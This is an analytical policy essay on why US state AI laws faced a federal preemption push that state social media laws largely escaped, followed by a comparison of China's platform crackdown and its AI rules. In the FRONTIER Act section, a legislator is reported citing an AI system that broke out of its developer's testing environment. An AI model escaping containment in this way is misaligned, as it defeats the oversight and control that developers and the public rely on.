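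Members of Congress mostly accept the goal of beating China, but not every policy that companies attach to it. The Senate, for example, voted 99–1 against restricting state AI laws. In 2024, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans wouldn't support meaningful AI regulation because it would endanger American dominance. His party already disliked regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the race argument influenced its position.

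State politicians have even less reason to give way, because they answer for harm to local people and nobody expects them to manage relations with China. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he campaigned against the AI industry's political money and won his race for the state Senate. One election proves little, but it fits the polls, in which many voters want America to lead and most still want rules. The race argument should therefore help companies more when they ask the White House for chip policy, contracts or faster permits than when they ask elected legislators to give up a safety law.

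## Why state AI laws faced a preemption push that state social media laws largely escaped

AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws, and President Trump has pressed for this since 2025, often by warning about China. Congress had passed no such law by the November 2026 elections. State social media laws have faced a weaker push for preemption, though two federal laws from the 1990s already override some of them, and judges have blocked others under the First Amendment. A children's bill in the House would have overridden more if Democrats hadn't demanded changes.

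### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI into their main budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if each provision is mainly about money. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal broadband money.

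*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators objected to the ban. Marsha Blackburn, whose home state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought this condition would nullify the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

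The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other senators who favoured preemption voted to remove his provision once it was clearly going to lose. The vote shows that supporters couldn't find a majority for this ban, which offered no federal rules in place of the state ones.

House Republican leaders tried again that November, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes, often with unrelated measures attached. Trump backed them, writing that "China will easily catch us in the AI race" if Congress didn't replace the 50 state regimes with one federal standard. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general opposed the attempt in a joint letter, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Pushes Back on Latest Attempt by Congress* (2025). Weaver and Cease, in *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*, quote the letter's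 warning about AI's risks to "the most vulnerable among us, our children". Congressional leaders left the ban out of the defence bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. Its opening section describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order objects that state laws force companies to comply with 50 sets of rules, that some build ideological bias into models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. It doesn't estimate how long any state law has delayed a developer.

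A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to use the powers they already had:

1. The attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.
3. States with laws on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, the money not needed for building networks. Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants, which could include a state's promise not to enforce its law while it receives the money.
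4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers.
6. White House advisers draft a bill for Congress.

Most of these steps are legally uncertain. The Supreme Court made the argument about state borders harder to make in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Conditions on federal grants generally need authority from Congress, and the Senate had just refused to attach this one. But the order could have an effect even if the government would lose in court, because a state may weaken a law rather than risk its broadband money and a lawsuit with the federal government.

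Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026 in a Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeated the order's passages on American dominance. The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March.

### What the order exempted

Section 8(b) of the order barred Trump's advisers from drafting a bill that would override lawful state AI laws on child safety, on data centres and other computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how a state buys and uses AI itself. The child safety exemption would cover a state law on companion chatbots for teenagers. Laws on teenagers' Instagram accounts need no exemption because the order does not concern them.

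The exemption in section 8(b) also applies only to the proposed bill. It does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

The White House released its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, they cover seven areas, the last of which is preemption. The administration wanted Congress to stop states from doing three things:

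- regulating the development of AI, because of interstate commerce and national security
- unduly burdening lawful uses of AI
- penalising developers when somebody else breaks the law with their model

The last of these resembles Section 230. The recommendations would let states keep their zoning powers and their "generally applicable" laws to protect children. A generally applicable law covers everyone. One example is a ban on child sexual abuse material that applies whether or not somebody made it with AI. A law written specifically for chatbots isn't generally applicable, so the recommendations may protect fewer child-safety laws than the order did.

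### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not from regulating their use. It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

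Unlike the 2025 moratorium, this draft would have set federal rules in place of the state laws it blocked. The largest developers would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. The maximum fine was $1 million a day. The draft's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk closely follow California's SB 53, so Congress would have adopted much of California's approach while stopping the state from going further.

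Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

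Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier models and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Trahan's office, the main change is that the new bill would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, leaving states free to legislate on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause, now supported the bill. The sponsors still wanted a single national standard for catastrophic risks.

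They also used competition to argue for regulation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Jay Obernolte's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". She cited the example of an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. The House referred the bill to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

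### Lawsuits against state AI laws

The administration's first court action against a state AI law concerned Colorado's 2024 law, which required businesses to take steps against discrimination when they used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case 15 days later. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because companies would have to prevent unintended differences between groups but could discriminate to increase diversity. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) quoted an official who said that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. This was irrelevant to the legal claim, because whether a law slows companies down doesn't affect whether it violates equal protection.

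Colorado replaced its law before any judge decided whether it was constitutional. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, who all expected the legislature to rewrite the law (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, concentrates on documentation, notice and consumers' rights when automated tools materially influence a decision about them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

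The companies got much of what they wanted, though probably not mainly because of the lawsuit. Polis, a Democrat, had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and in March, before xAI sued, he published a proposal to remove its bias audits. He had also supported the ten-year moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The threat of federal action may have strengthened his position with reluctant legislators.

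xAI has done worse in California, where it challenged the training-data law that the June draft would have overridden. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The case was before a federal appeals court in July, when the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief supporting transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

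### State social media laws in court

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop social media platforms from removing certain political speech. After 2022 most new state laws on social media concerned children. Some require platforms to check users' ages and get a parent's consent, while others regulate design, for example by restricting personalised feeds. In March 2025 Utah passed the first law that makes app stores check ages, which moves that task from Meta to Apple and Google.

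NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, has challenged many of these laws under the First Amendment. It mainly argues that people have a right to read and publish lawful speech without first proving their age, and that platforms have a right to decide how to present it. The table shows some of the leading cases. Another trade group and a group of students brought the Texas challenge.

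| State law | Main requirement | What courts did by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida and Texas, 2021 | Limits on removing political speech | The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts in 2024 |
| California, 2022 | Services that children are likely to use must consider their safety in design | A judge blocked it in 2023 and again in 2025 |
| Arkansas, 2023 | Age checks and parental consent | A judge struck it down in March 2025 |
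| California, 2024 | Parental consent for personalised feeds | An appeals court let most of it stand |
| Mississippi, 2024 | Age checks and parental consent | The Supreme Court allowed enforcement while the case continued |
| Florida, 2024 | No accounts for children under 14 on some platforms | An appeals court allowed enforcement while the case continued |
| Texas, 2025 | Age checks by app stores | A judge blocked it days before it took effect |

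The platforms won most of the early cases, but in 2025 states began to win some. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, applying a more lenient test than the one courts had used to reject similar laws. Two months later the Court let Mississippi enforce its social media law for the time being, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

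So far, judges have weakened state social media laws more than Trump's preemption push has weakened state AI laws. Colorado rewrote one AI law under pressure from several sources. Judges struck down Arkansas's social media law entirely, and California's design law had not taken full effect three years after it passed.

### Federal preemption from the 1990s

Platforms could also invoke Section 230, which bars claims under state laws that are inconsistent with it. In an early case, an anonymous AOL user posted fake advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man. Zeran received death threats and sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 overrode his claim, even though AOL knew about the posts.

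The same clause defeats state laws. In 2012 a judge blocked a Washington state law that made it a crime to publish sexual advertisements showing minors, partly because Section 230 overrode it. Most state attorneys general then asked Congress for an exception. Congress didn't pass one until 2018, and it covered only sex trafficking and related crimes. In 2025 another judge relied on Section 230 to strike down a California law that required platforms to remove deceptive AI-generated videos of election candidates. Although the law concerned AI, Section 230 applied because users had posted the videos.

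The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It also bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its rules. In *Jones v. Google*, a federal appeals court ruled that families could still sue Google under state law for tracking young children on YouTube, because the state laws prohibited the same conduct as COPPA and so were not inconsistent with it. States also have room to protect teenagers, since COPPA's requirements stop at age 13.

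These two laws leave a large gap, which state legislators have tried to fill with rules on design and on older children. But a platform can argue in court that federal law already preempts a new state law. A frontier developer that objects to SB 53 has no comparable federal statute to cite, so it has more reason to ask Congress for one.

### Privacy bills and the KIDS Act

Preemption was a central dispute in data privacy long before Trump's order. After California passed a privacy law in 2018 and other states followed, companies asked for one national standard, as AI companies later did. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 to approve the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have overridden most state privacy laws. California's officials objected that it would weaken the state's protections and stop them from adding more. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San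 Francisco, declined to bring the bill to a vote in that form. The dispute returned in 2024 with another privacy bill, and the same committee cancelled its meeting on it shortly before the scheduled start. In both years, legislators also disagreed over whether individuals should be able to sue companies.

The children's bill followed a similar course but got further. In March 2026 the same committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, and only Republicans voted for it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) reports that Democrats thought it would override too many state laws without setting an adequate federal standard. In June the committee's leaders agreed to let states pass stricter laws and added privacy protections for minors. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the new version "a floor,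 not the ceiling". The House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

The bill requires platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Blackburn and two Democratic senators oppose it because they want a "duty of care", a stricter legal obligation to prevent harm to children. Pallone says states could still impose a duty of care under the House bill. But critics fear platforms would use the weaker federal standard as a defence in the lawsuits that parents are bringing.

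The KIDS Act also requires parental controls for AI chatbots. The House therefore voted for minimum rules that states can exceed in a bill that covers both social media and AI. Less than a month earlier, Obernolte and Trahan had proposed a temporary limit on how strict state laws on AI development could be.

### Testing the explanations

The administration's choice of target suggests that fear of losing to China was not the main reason for the stronger push against state AI laws, though it is the most obvious explanation and the one Trump gives. An administration driven mainly by that fear should have concentrated on laws that slow frontier developers. The only law Trump named in his order, and the first one his lawyers attacked, was Colorado's, which dealt mainly with how businesses use AI to judge people. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports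 that David Sacks said models shouldn't have to alter truthful output to comply with diversity rules. Someone concerned about a race for adoption could also object to the Colorado law, but the administration's legal case was about discrimination and free speech.

The race explanation fits the later proposals better. Trump's recommendations to Congress cited national security as a reason to keep states from regulating AI development, and the June draft would have overridden only state laws on AI development. Even so, companies sought preemption of privacy laws without relying much on the race argument, so they would probably have sought it for AI laws anyway. Complying with many different state laws is expensive regardless of competition with China. But social media policy has no equivalent of a president campaigning against state laws, threatening states' funding and creating a team of lawyers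 to sue them. The race argument probably explains that escalation better than it explains the companies' original request.

The race argument for preemption also relies on a doubtful contrast between a fragmented America and a unified China. Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* that China's local governments play a pivotal role in carrying out AI policy and experimenting with it. The American patchwork may still be harder to manage, because China's central government can end a local experiment it dislikes and Washington usually can't. Wu also argues that technology companies in both countries exploit differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests, so the patchwork is less purely a burden than they suggest.

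Child safety's appeal to both parties explains which AI laws the preemption campaign spared. The most useful evidence is Section 8(b), where Trump told his advisers to leave alone state laws protecting children from chatbots, but not laws against algorithmic discrimination. The companies, the technology and the Chinese competition are the same in both cases. He did so after the Senate compromise had collapsed over child safety and 36 attorneys general had written to Congress about children. The day before he signed the order, 42 attorneys general demanded safety tests and warnings from 13 technology companies over their chatbots.

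Political risk explains the exemptions in section 8(b) better than concern about delay does. The section exempts state laws on children's chatbots and on data centres, both subjects on which voters of both parties want local protection. Rules for children's chatbots may not slow frontier research much, so exempting them is compatible with the race argument. But a state that refuses to allow data centres could delay frontier development far more than one that requires a safety report, so the race argument can't explain why data centre laws are exempt too.

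Concern for child safety only partly explains why state social media laws largely escaped preemption. It helped turn the KIDS Act into a minimum standard that states could exceed, but the committee's Republicans had first approved a version that would have overridden many state laws, even though the bill was written to protect children. Judges also blocked the Arkansas and California laws despite arguments that they protected children.

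Platforms could also defeat state laws in court. A company that can have a law struck down doesn't need 60 votes in the Senate, and winning in court doesn't create federal rules it must then follow. Lawsuits work less well for frontier developers, because SB 53 mostly concerns what they disclose, whereas an age check restricts what users can read. Developers could argue that compulsory disclosure violates their freedom of speech, as xAI is doing in California, but that argument failed at the first stage. If platforms put less pressure on Congress because they could sue, they should have pressed harder once states began winning in court in 2025. The House committee's attempt to override state children's laws in March 2026 fits that prediction, though it doesn't show that platforms were behind the attempt.

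Section 230 probably matters as much as the First Amendment. It had protected platforms for 25 years by the time states began passing child-safety laws, while AI developers had no federal protection. Trump's proposal to protect developers from penalties for other people's crimes would give them part of what platforms already had. But Section 230 can't explain the whole difference, because Congress didn't override state privacy rules either, even though no comparable federal law protected companies from them.

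Timing made the AI campaign more urgent. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in 2025, by Quinlan's count, while Congress had no general AI law and Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. Companies had seen the danger of waiting in 2022, when California's representatives, defending their state's strong privacy law, were powerful enough to stop a federal privacy bill that nearly everyone on the committee supported. AI companies therefore had reason to seek preemption before more states passed laws that those states' members of Congress would fight to keep. They also put money into the 2026 midterms, partly to win preemption.

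Existing legal protection and success in court best explain why social media platforms put less effort into seeking a new federal limit on state laws. AI developers had no such protection, which, along with timing, explains why they wanted a limit so early. The race argument gave the president a reason to support them, but it didn't lead Congress to pass a law or outweigh political support for child safety.

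The next Congress will change some of these conditions because Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. The FRONTIER Act suggests that both parties might accept one national rule for catastrophic risks, with states free to regulate nearly everything else. California, New York and Illinois would then have to decide whether a federal law is worth giving up their own frontier laws.

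## China's platform crackdown and its AI rules compared

China has regulated both its platforms and its AI developers, at times more harshly than anything Congress has considered, although American legislators who propose AI rules often hear that China will not impose any on its own companies. The campaign against platforms was sudden and expensive, while the AI rules came in smaller steps, and officials softened the most important one before it took effect. Some scholars attribute the softer approach to rivalry with America, but China's economy was also in trouble by then.

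### The 2020–2022 campaign

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which ran the payments app Alipay and arranged small loans through it. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in what would have been the largest listing ever. On 2 November four regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant funded only about 2% of the loans it arranged, so the rule threatened its business model. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), President Xi Jinping made that decision himself.

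About a week later the competition regulator published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms. The law professor Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that officials everywhere took the two drafts as a signal that the leadership wanted action. Agencies responsible for banking, competition, data security and education then all went after large technology companies.

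In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 sales in China, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. That July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, began a security investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York. The CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's app and a year later fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. The government also banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry.

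In September 2021 the Chinese government limited under-18s to one hour of online gaming, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Game companies must check players' real names and identity numbers, though children can get round this by using an adult's details. No American child-safety law sets a limit nearly as strict.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, were the campaign's most lasting result. Sheehan traces them to 2017, when the Communist Party objected that ByteDance's apps let software decide what news people saw. Platforms must now adjust their trending topics by hand to suit the government's priorities. But the rules also cover problems that worry Americans. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, and companies may not design algorithms that encourage addiction or overspending. Regulators added protections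 for delivery workers after journalists and academics showed how scheduling software endangered riders.

The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that platforms added the off switch, but that nobody could enforce the duty to "actively transmit positive energy". The rules also created a registry in which companies must describe algorithms that can shape public opinion and the data used to train them. Every major AI rule since has built on that registry.

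### Why the campaign began and ended

Zhang explains the campaign partly by how Chinese officials get promoted. Because their superiors judge them, regulators left platforms alone and rarely examined their mergers while the leadership wanted innovation. The companies expanded recklessly. When the leadership changed its mind, the same officials hurried to prove their loyalty, and enforcement went too far. Zhang's book *High Wire* sets out a broader theory of how leaders, regulators and companies respond to one another. *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix 2024) calls this theory a "dynamic pyramid model". The model predicts long neglect, then a sudden crackdown, then a retreat once the damage becomes obvious.

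The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on politics and on Chinese leaders' confidence. Xi was campaigning against inequality and tightening control before the party's hundredth anniversary in 2021. The economy grew by 8.4% that year, and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition, so leaders thought they had room to be strict.

Rivalry with America may also have encouraged the crackdown. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that China used the campaign to push platform companies towards technologies such as AI and driverless cars. A government that wants engineers to build those things has a reason to make shopping apps and online lending less profitable. Mark Zuckerberg had argued the opposite in 2018, that restraining American platforms would help China.

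The motives for the crackdown varied from case to case. Ant's lending raised real financial risks, Didi held sensitive data about journeys, and tutoring was a heavy expense for families.

Chinese technology companies lost $1.1 trillion in value, partly because of regulation and partly because of pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and rising interest rates abroad. Zhang reports that venture capitalists also became reluctant to invest and entrepreneurs put off starting companies.

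The campaign had no official end. In March 2022 Vice Premier Liu He called for regulators to finish their work on platforms quickly. The economy grew by only 3.1% that year, and in December the leadership promised to support platform companies. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, which investors took as a sign that the campaign was over. Leaders had not yet solved the problems they had complained about, so the timing suggests that they stopped because they needed growth and jobs.

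### From deepfakes to chatbots

China's first rules on AI-generated content date from the same period. They cover "deep synthesis", a term the technology company Tencent popularised because it sounded less alarming than "deepfakes". Companies must label content that could mislead people, check users' real names and remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice. The CAC finished the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

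The CAC quickly decided that these rules were inadequate for chatbots, because labeling fake videos does little to control what a chatbot writes. In April 2023 it published draft rules on generative AI that would have required companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could have done.

Sheehan describes Chinese rule-making as a funnel with four layers. A change in the world creates a problem, party ideology limits the acceptable answers, scholars and companies argue about solutions, and ministries write the text. Xi had intervened personally against Ant, but Sheehan found no sign that he was managing the details of AI rules, which left more room for argument. Chinese academics discussed the draft rules publicly and suggested changes, while Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, lobbied quietly.

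The final measures, published in July 2023, were much milder. The table draws on Zhang's comparison of the two texts.

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal business use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public can't use the service |
| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Only services that can influence public opinion |
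| Accuracy | Companies must guarantee it | Companies must take suitable steps to improve it |
| Illegal output | Companies must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
| Users who break the rules | Companies must suspend or end their service | Companies may warn them or limit what they can do |
| Political content | Must reflect "core socialist values" | Unchanged |

The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final version. The state planning agency, whose main job is economic growth, signed second.

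### What a company must do before release

A company must complete several steps to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The measures themselves are short, so much of the detail comes from a technical standard that a government committee published in 2024.

1. It checks its training data. If more than 5% of a sample from one source is illegal or harmful, the company may not use that source.
2. It tests the model with a large bank of questions on subjects from subversion of the state to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
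3. It tests what the model refuses to answer. The model must turn down at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.
4. It describes the algorithm and its data sources in the registry.
5. It sends a security assessment to the CAC's local office and waits for clearance.

These steps caused delays at first. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, reports that some companies waited several months and others gave up on chatbots for industrial AI. The burden then fell. Zhang reports that the CAC licensed 11 companies just over two weeks after the measures took effect, and that by the end of 2023 many companies only had to register their assessment. The Carnegie Endowment counts 64 registered services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, although part of that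 increase is because more companies had services to register.

Sheehan credits experience for some of the improvement. When CAC officials first met with companies, the companies had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms. Over years of meetings, the officials learned which questions were worth asking.

All these checks apply to services for the public. A developer can train a larger model, use it internally and sell it to other businesses without passing them. The checks can therefore delay a product's launch, but they do little to slow the research that matters most to people who fear a race to superintelligence.

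### Labels, a missing law and AI companions

In 2023 the State Council said it would prepare a general AI law, and Sheehan expected the law to bring the separate rules together. China then postponed the law and kept adding narrower rules, an approach officials call "small, fast, flexible".

Since September 2025, companies have had to mark AI-generated content with a visible label and hidden data in the file. In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and also calls for ethical standards, risk assessment and safety supervision. It mostly sets goals for the government rather than duties for companies, although the amendments also raised fines for serious security failures. In March 2026 regulators told organisations whose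 AI work might pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees. Some projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The rules on human-like AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, have had a much more visible effect. They cover services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, and exempt ordinary assistants and customer service. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* sets out the main duties:

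- Companies may not encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users against their own interests.
- They may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.
- They must remind everyone to take a break after two hours of continuous use.
- They must step in when a user appears suicidal, and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
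- They must complete a safety assessment at launch, after major changes, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores have to check that a company has filed it.

Singer and Sheehan warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (February 2026) that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, responded to the rules by closing their custom characters with about ten days' notice. Some users lost characters they had modelled on dead relatives. But ByteDance sent Doubao's users to another of its apps, which specialises in such characters, and smaller apps kept running. The rules may therefore have moved some emotional dependence to other apps without reducing it.

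The government's reasons were partly domestic. The Star's *Women are falling in love with AI. It’s a problem for Beijing* (2026) links the official concern to China's falling birth rate, because the party wants young women to marry and have children. According to ChinaTalk's *Why America Builds AI Girlfriends and China Makes AI Boyfriends*, a 2025 government safety framework lists addiction to human-like AI above loss of control, followed by challenges to the social order, including to traditional views on childbirth.

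### Did rivalry soften the AI rules?

Zhang thinks rivalry helped soften China's AI rules. American chip controls had made it harder for Chinese developers to compete, which gave the government less reason to burden them further. ChatGPT had also shown that China was behind. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, summed up the mood by writing that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. The exemption for research fits this explanation well, since it protects the work that matters most for catching up.

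*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and finds a version of America's "Regulation Sacrifice" in China. But Abiri concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders can't see the Chinese government's internal debates and have to infer its motives from speeches and successive drafts.

The timing doesn't settle the question either. The US chip controls and ChatGPT both came in late 2022, when China's economy was faltering and people were protesting against pandemic lockdowns. By June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3%, so even a government worried only about jobs would have had good reason to soften the draft AI rules that summer.

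Rules that had little to do with the AI race help separate the causes. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses and investors, the CAC proposed to drop security assessments for most routine transfers of data abroad. That December another regulator proposed limits on spending in video games. Tencent and NetEase together lost nearly $80 billion in market value in a day, and the proposal disappeared from the regulator's website within weeks. If the government was easing rules on data transfers and video games too, fear of falling behind in AI can't be the main explanation.

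The video game episode also suggests that the crackdown had taught investors to sell at the first sign of another campaign, so a harsh draft now did more financial damage than it would have in 2019. Zhang reads the final AI measures partly as a message to those investors that the government wanted the industry to grow.

Chinese regulators had also softened drafts in better times. Years before ChatGPT, the first draft of China's e-commerce law had eight detailed data protection provisions, and most were dropped after technology companies lobbied against them.

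The Carnegie Endowment suggests another reason, unrelated to growth or rivalry. If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, only one user sees it, whereas a social media post can reach millions. Censors may therefore have felt able to tolerate more mistakes from chatbots than from platforms.

Rivalry probably contributed to the exemption for research, but the weak economy and the memory of the crackdown better explain the government's leniency towards business in general.

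Later events support the view that rivalry with America plays a limited role in China's AI regulation. The Carnegie Endowment argues that China's government tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when both are weak. DeepSeek's success in 2025 broke this pattern, because Chinese AI looked strong while the economy did not. Since then officials have tightened rules on labeling AI content and on AI companions, while pressing industry to adopt AI through the AI+ initiative. China did not spare its two largest AI apps, as it should have if competition with America made it reluctant to regulate AI of any kind. It seems to protect research and industrial uses more than consumer products, much as President Trump's order on state AI laws spared rules protecting children from chatbots.

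### The claim that China will not regulate

In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an AI security order because he didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a slightly weaker version two weeks later. Sheehan points out that China already required far more of its developers than either version would have required of American ones, and that Chinese AI had largely caught up in the meantime.

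China's AI rules disprove the claim that the country doesn't regulate AI. Its progress under those rules is weaker evidence that regulation is harmless, because China might have caught up sooner without them. Sheehan himself says the rules didn't cause that progress, which he attributes mostly to researchers, engineering and money.

The purpose of the checks also matters. Scott Singer, a Carnegie researcher, told The New York Times (*Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*) that China's rules focus on controlling information and protecting data, whereas California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks.

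| Purpose | What China requires | Relevance to American proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Political control | Tests of answers on forbidden subjects, and screening of training data | The First Amendment would rule out an American version |
| Protection of users | Labels, break reminders and limits on companions for minors | Similar to many state laws, with little effect on frontier research |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Broad goals in law, ethics reviews for some projects and voluntary commitments | Less specific than SB 53 |

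The categories overlap in practice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and regulators could use the registry and the testing system to look for dangerous abilities as well as forbidden opinions. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents from the two countries and finds at least moderate agreement on every major type of risk except privacy. But the comparison covers only the risks that the documents describe, so it is weak evidence of what either government enforces.

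The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* warns that Chinese models can keep their built-in political censorship even after foreign developers adapt them. This is a reason to be careful about using those models, but not for American developers to skip safety tests.

Some Americans have used China's rules to argue for regulation at home. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called them a "wake up call" and warned against letting China write the world's rules for AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, cites China's rules on companion apps in urging American security agencies to examine whether foreign governments could use such apps to influence people (FDD, 2026). It doesn't want America to copy the rules.

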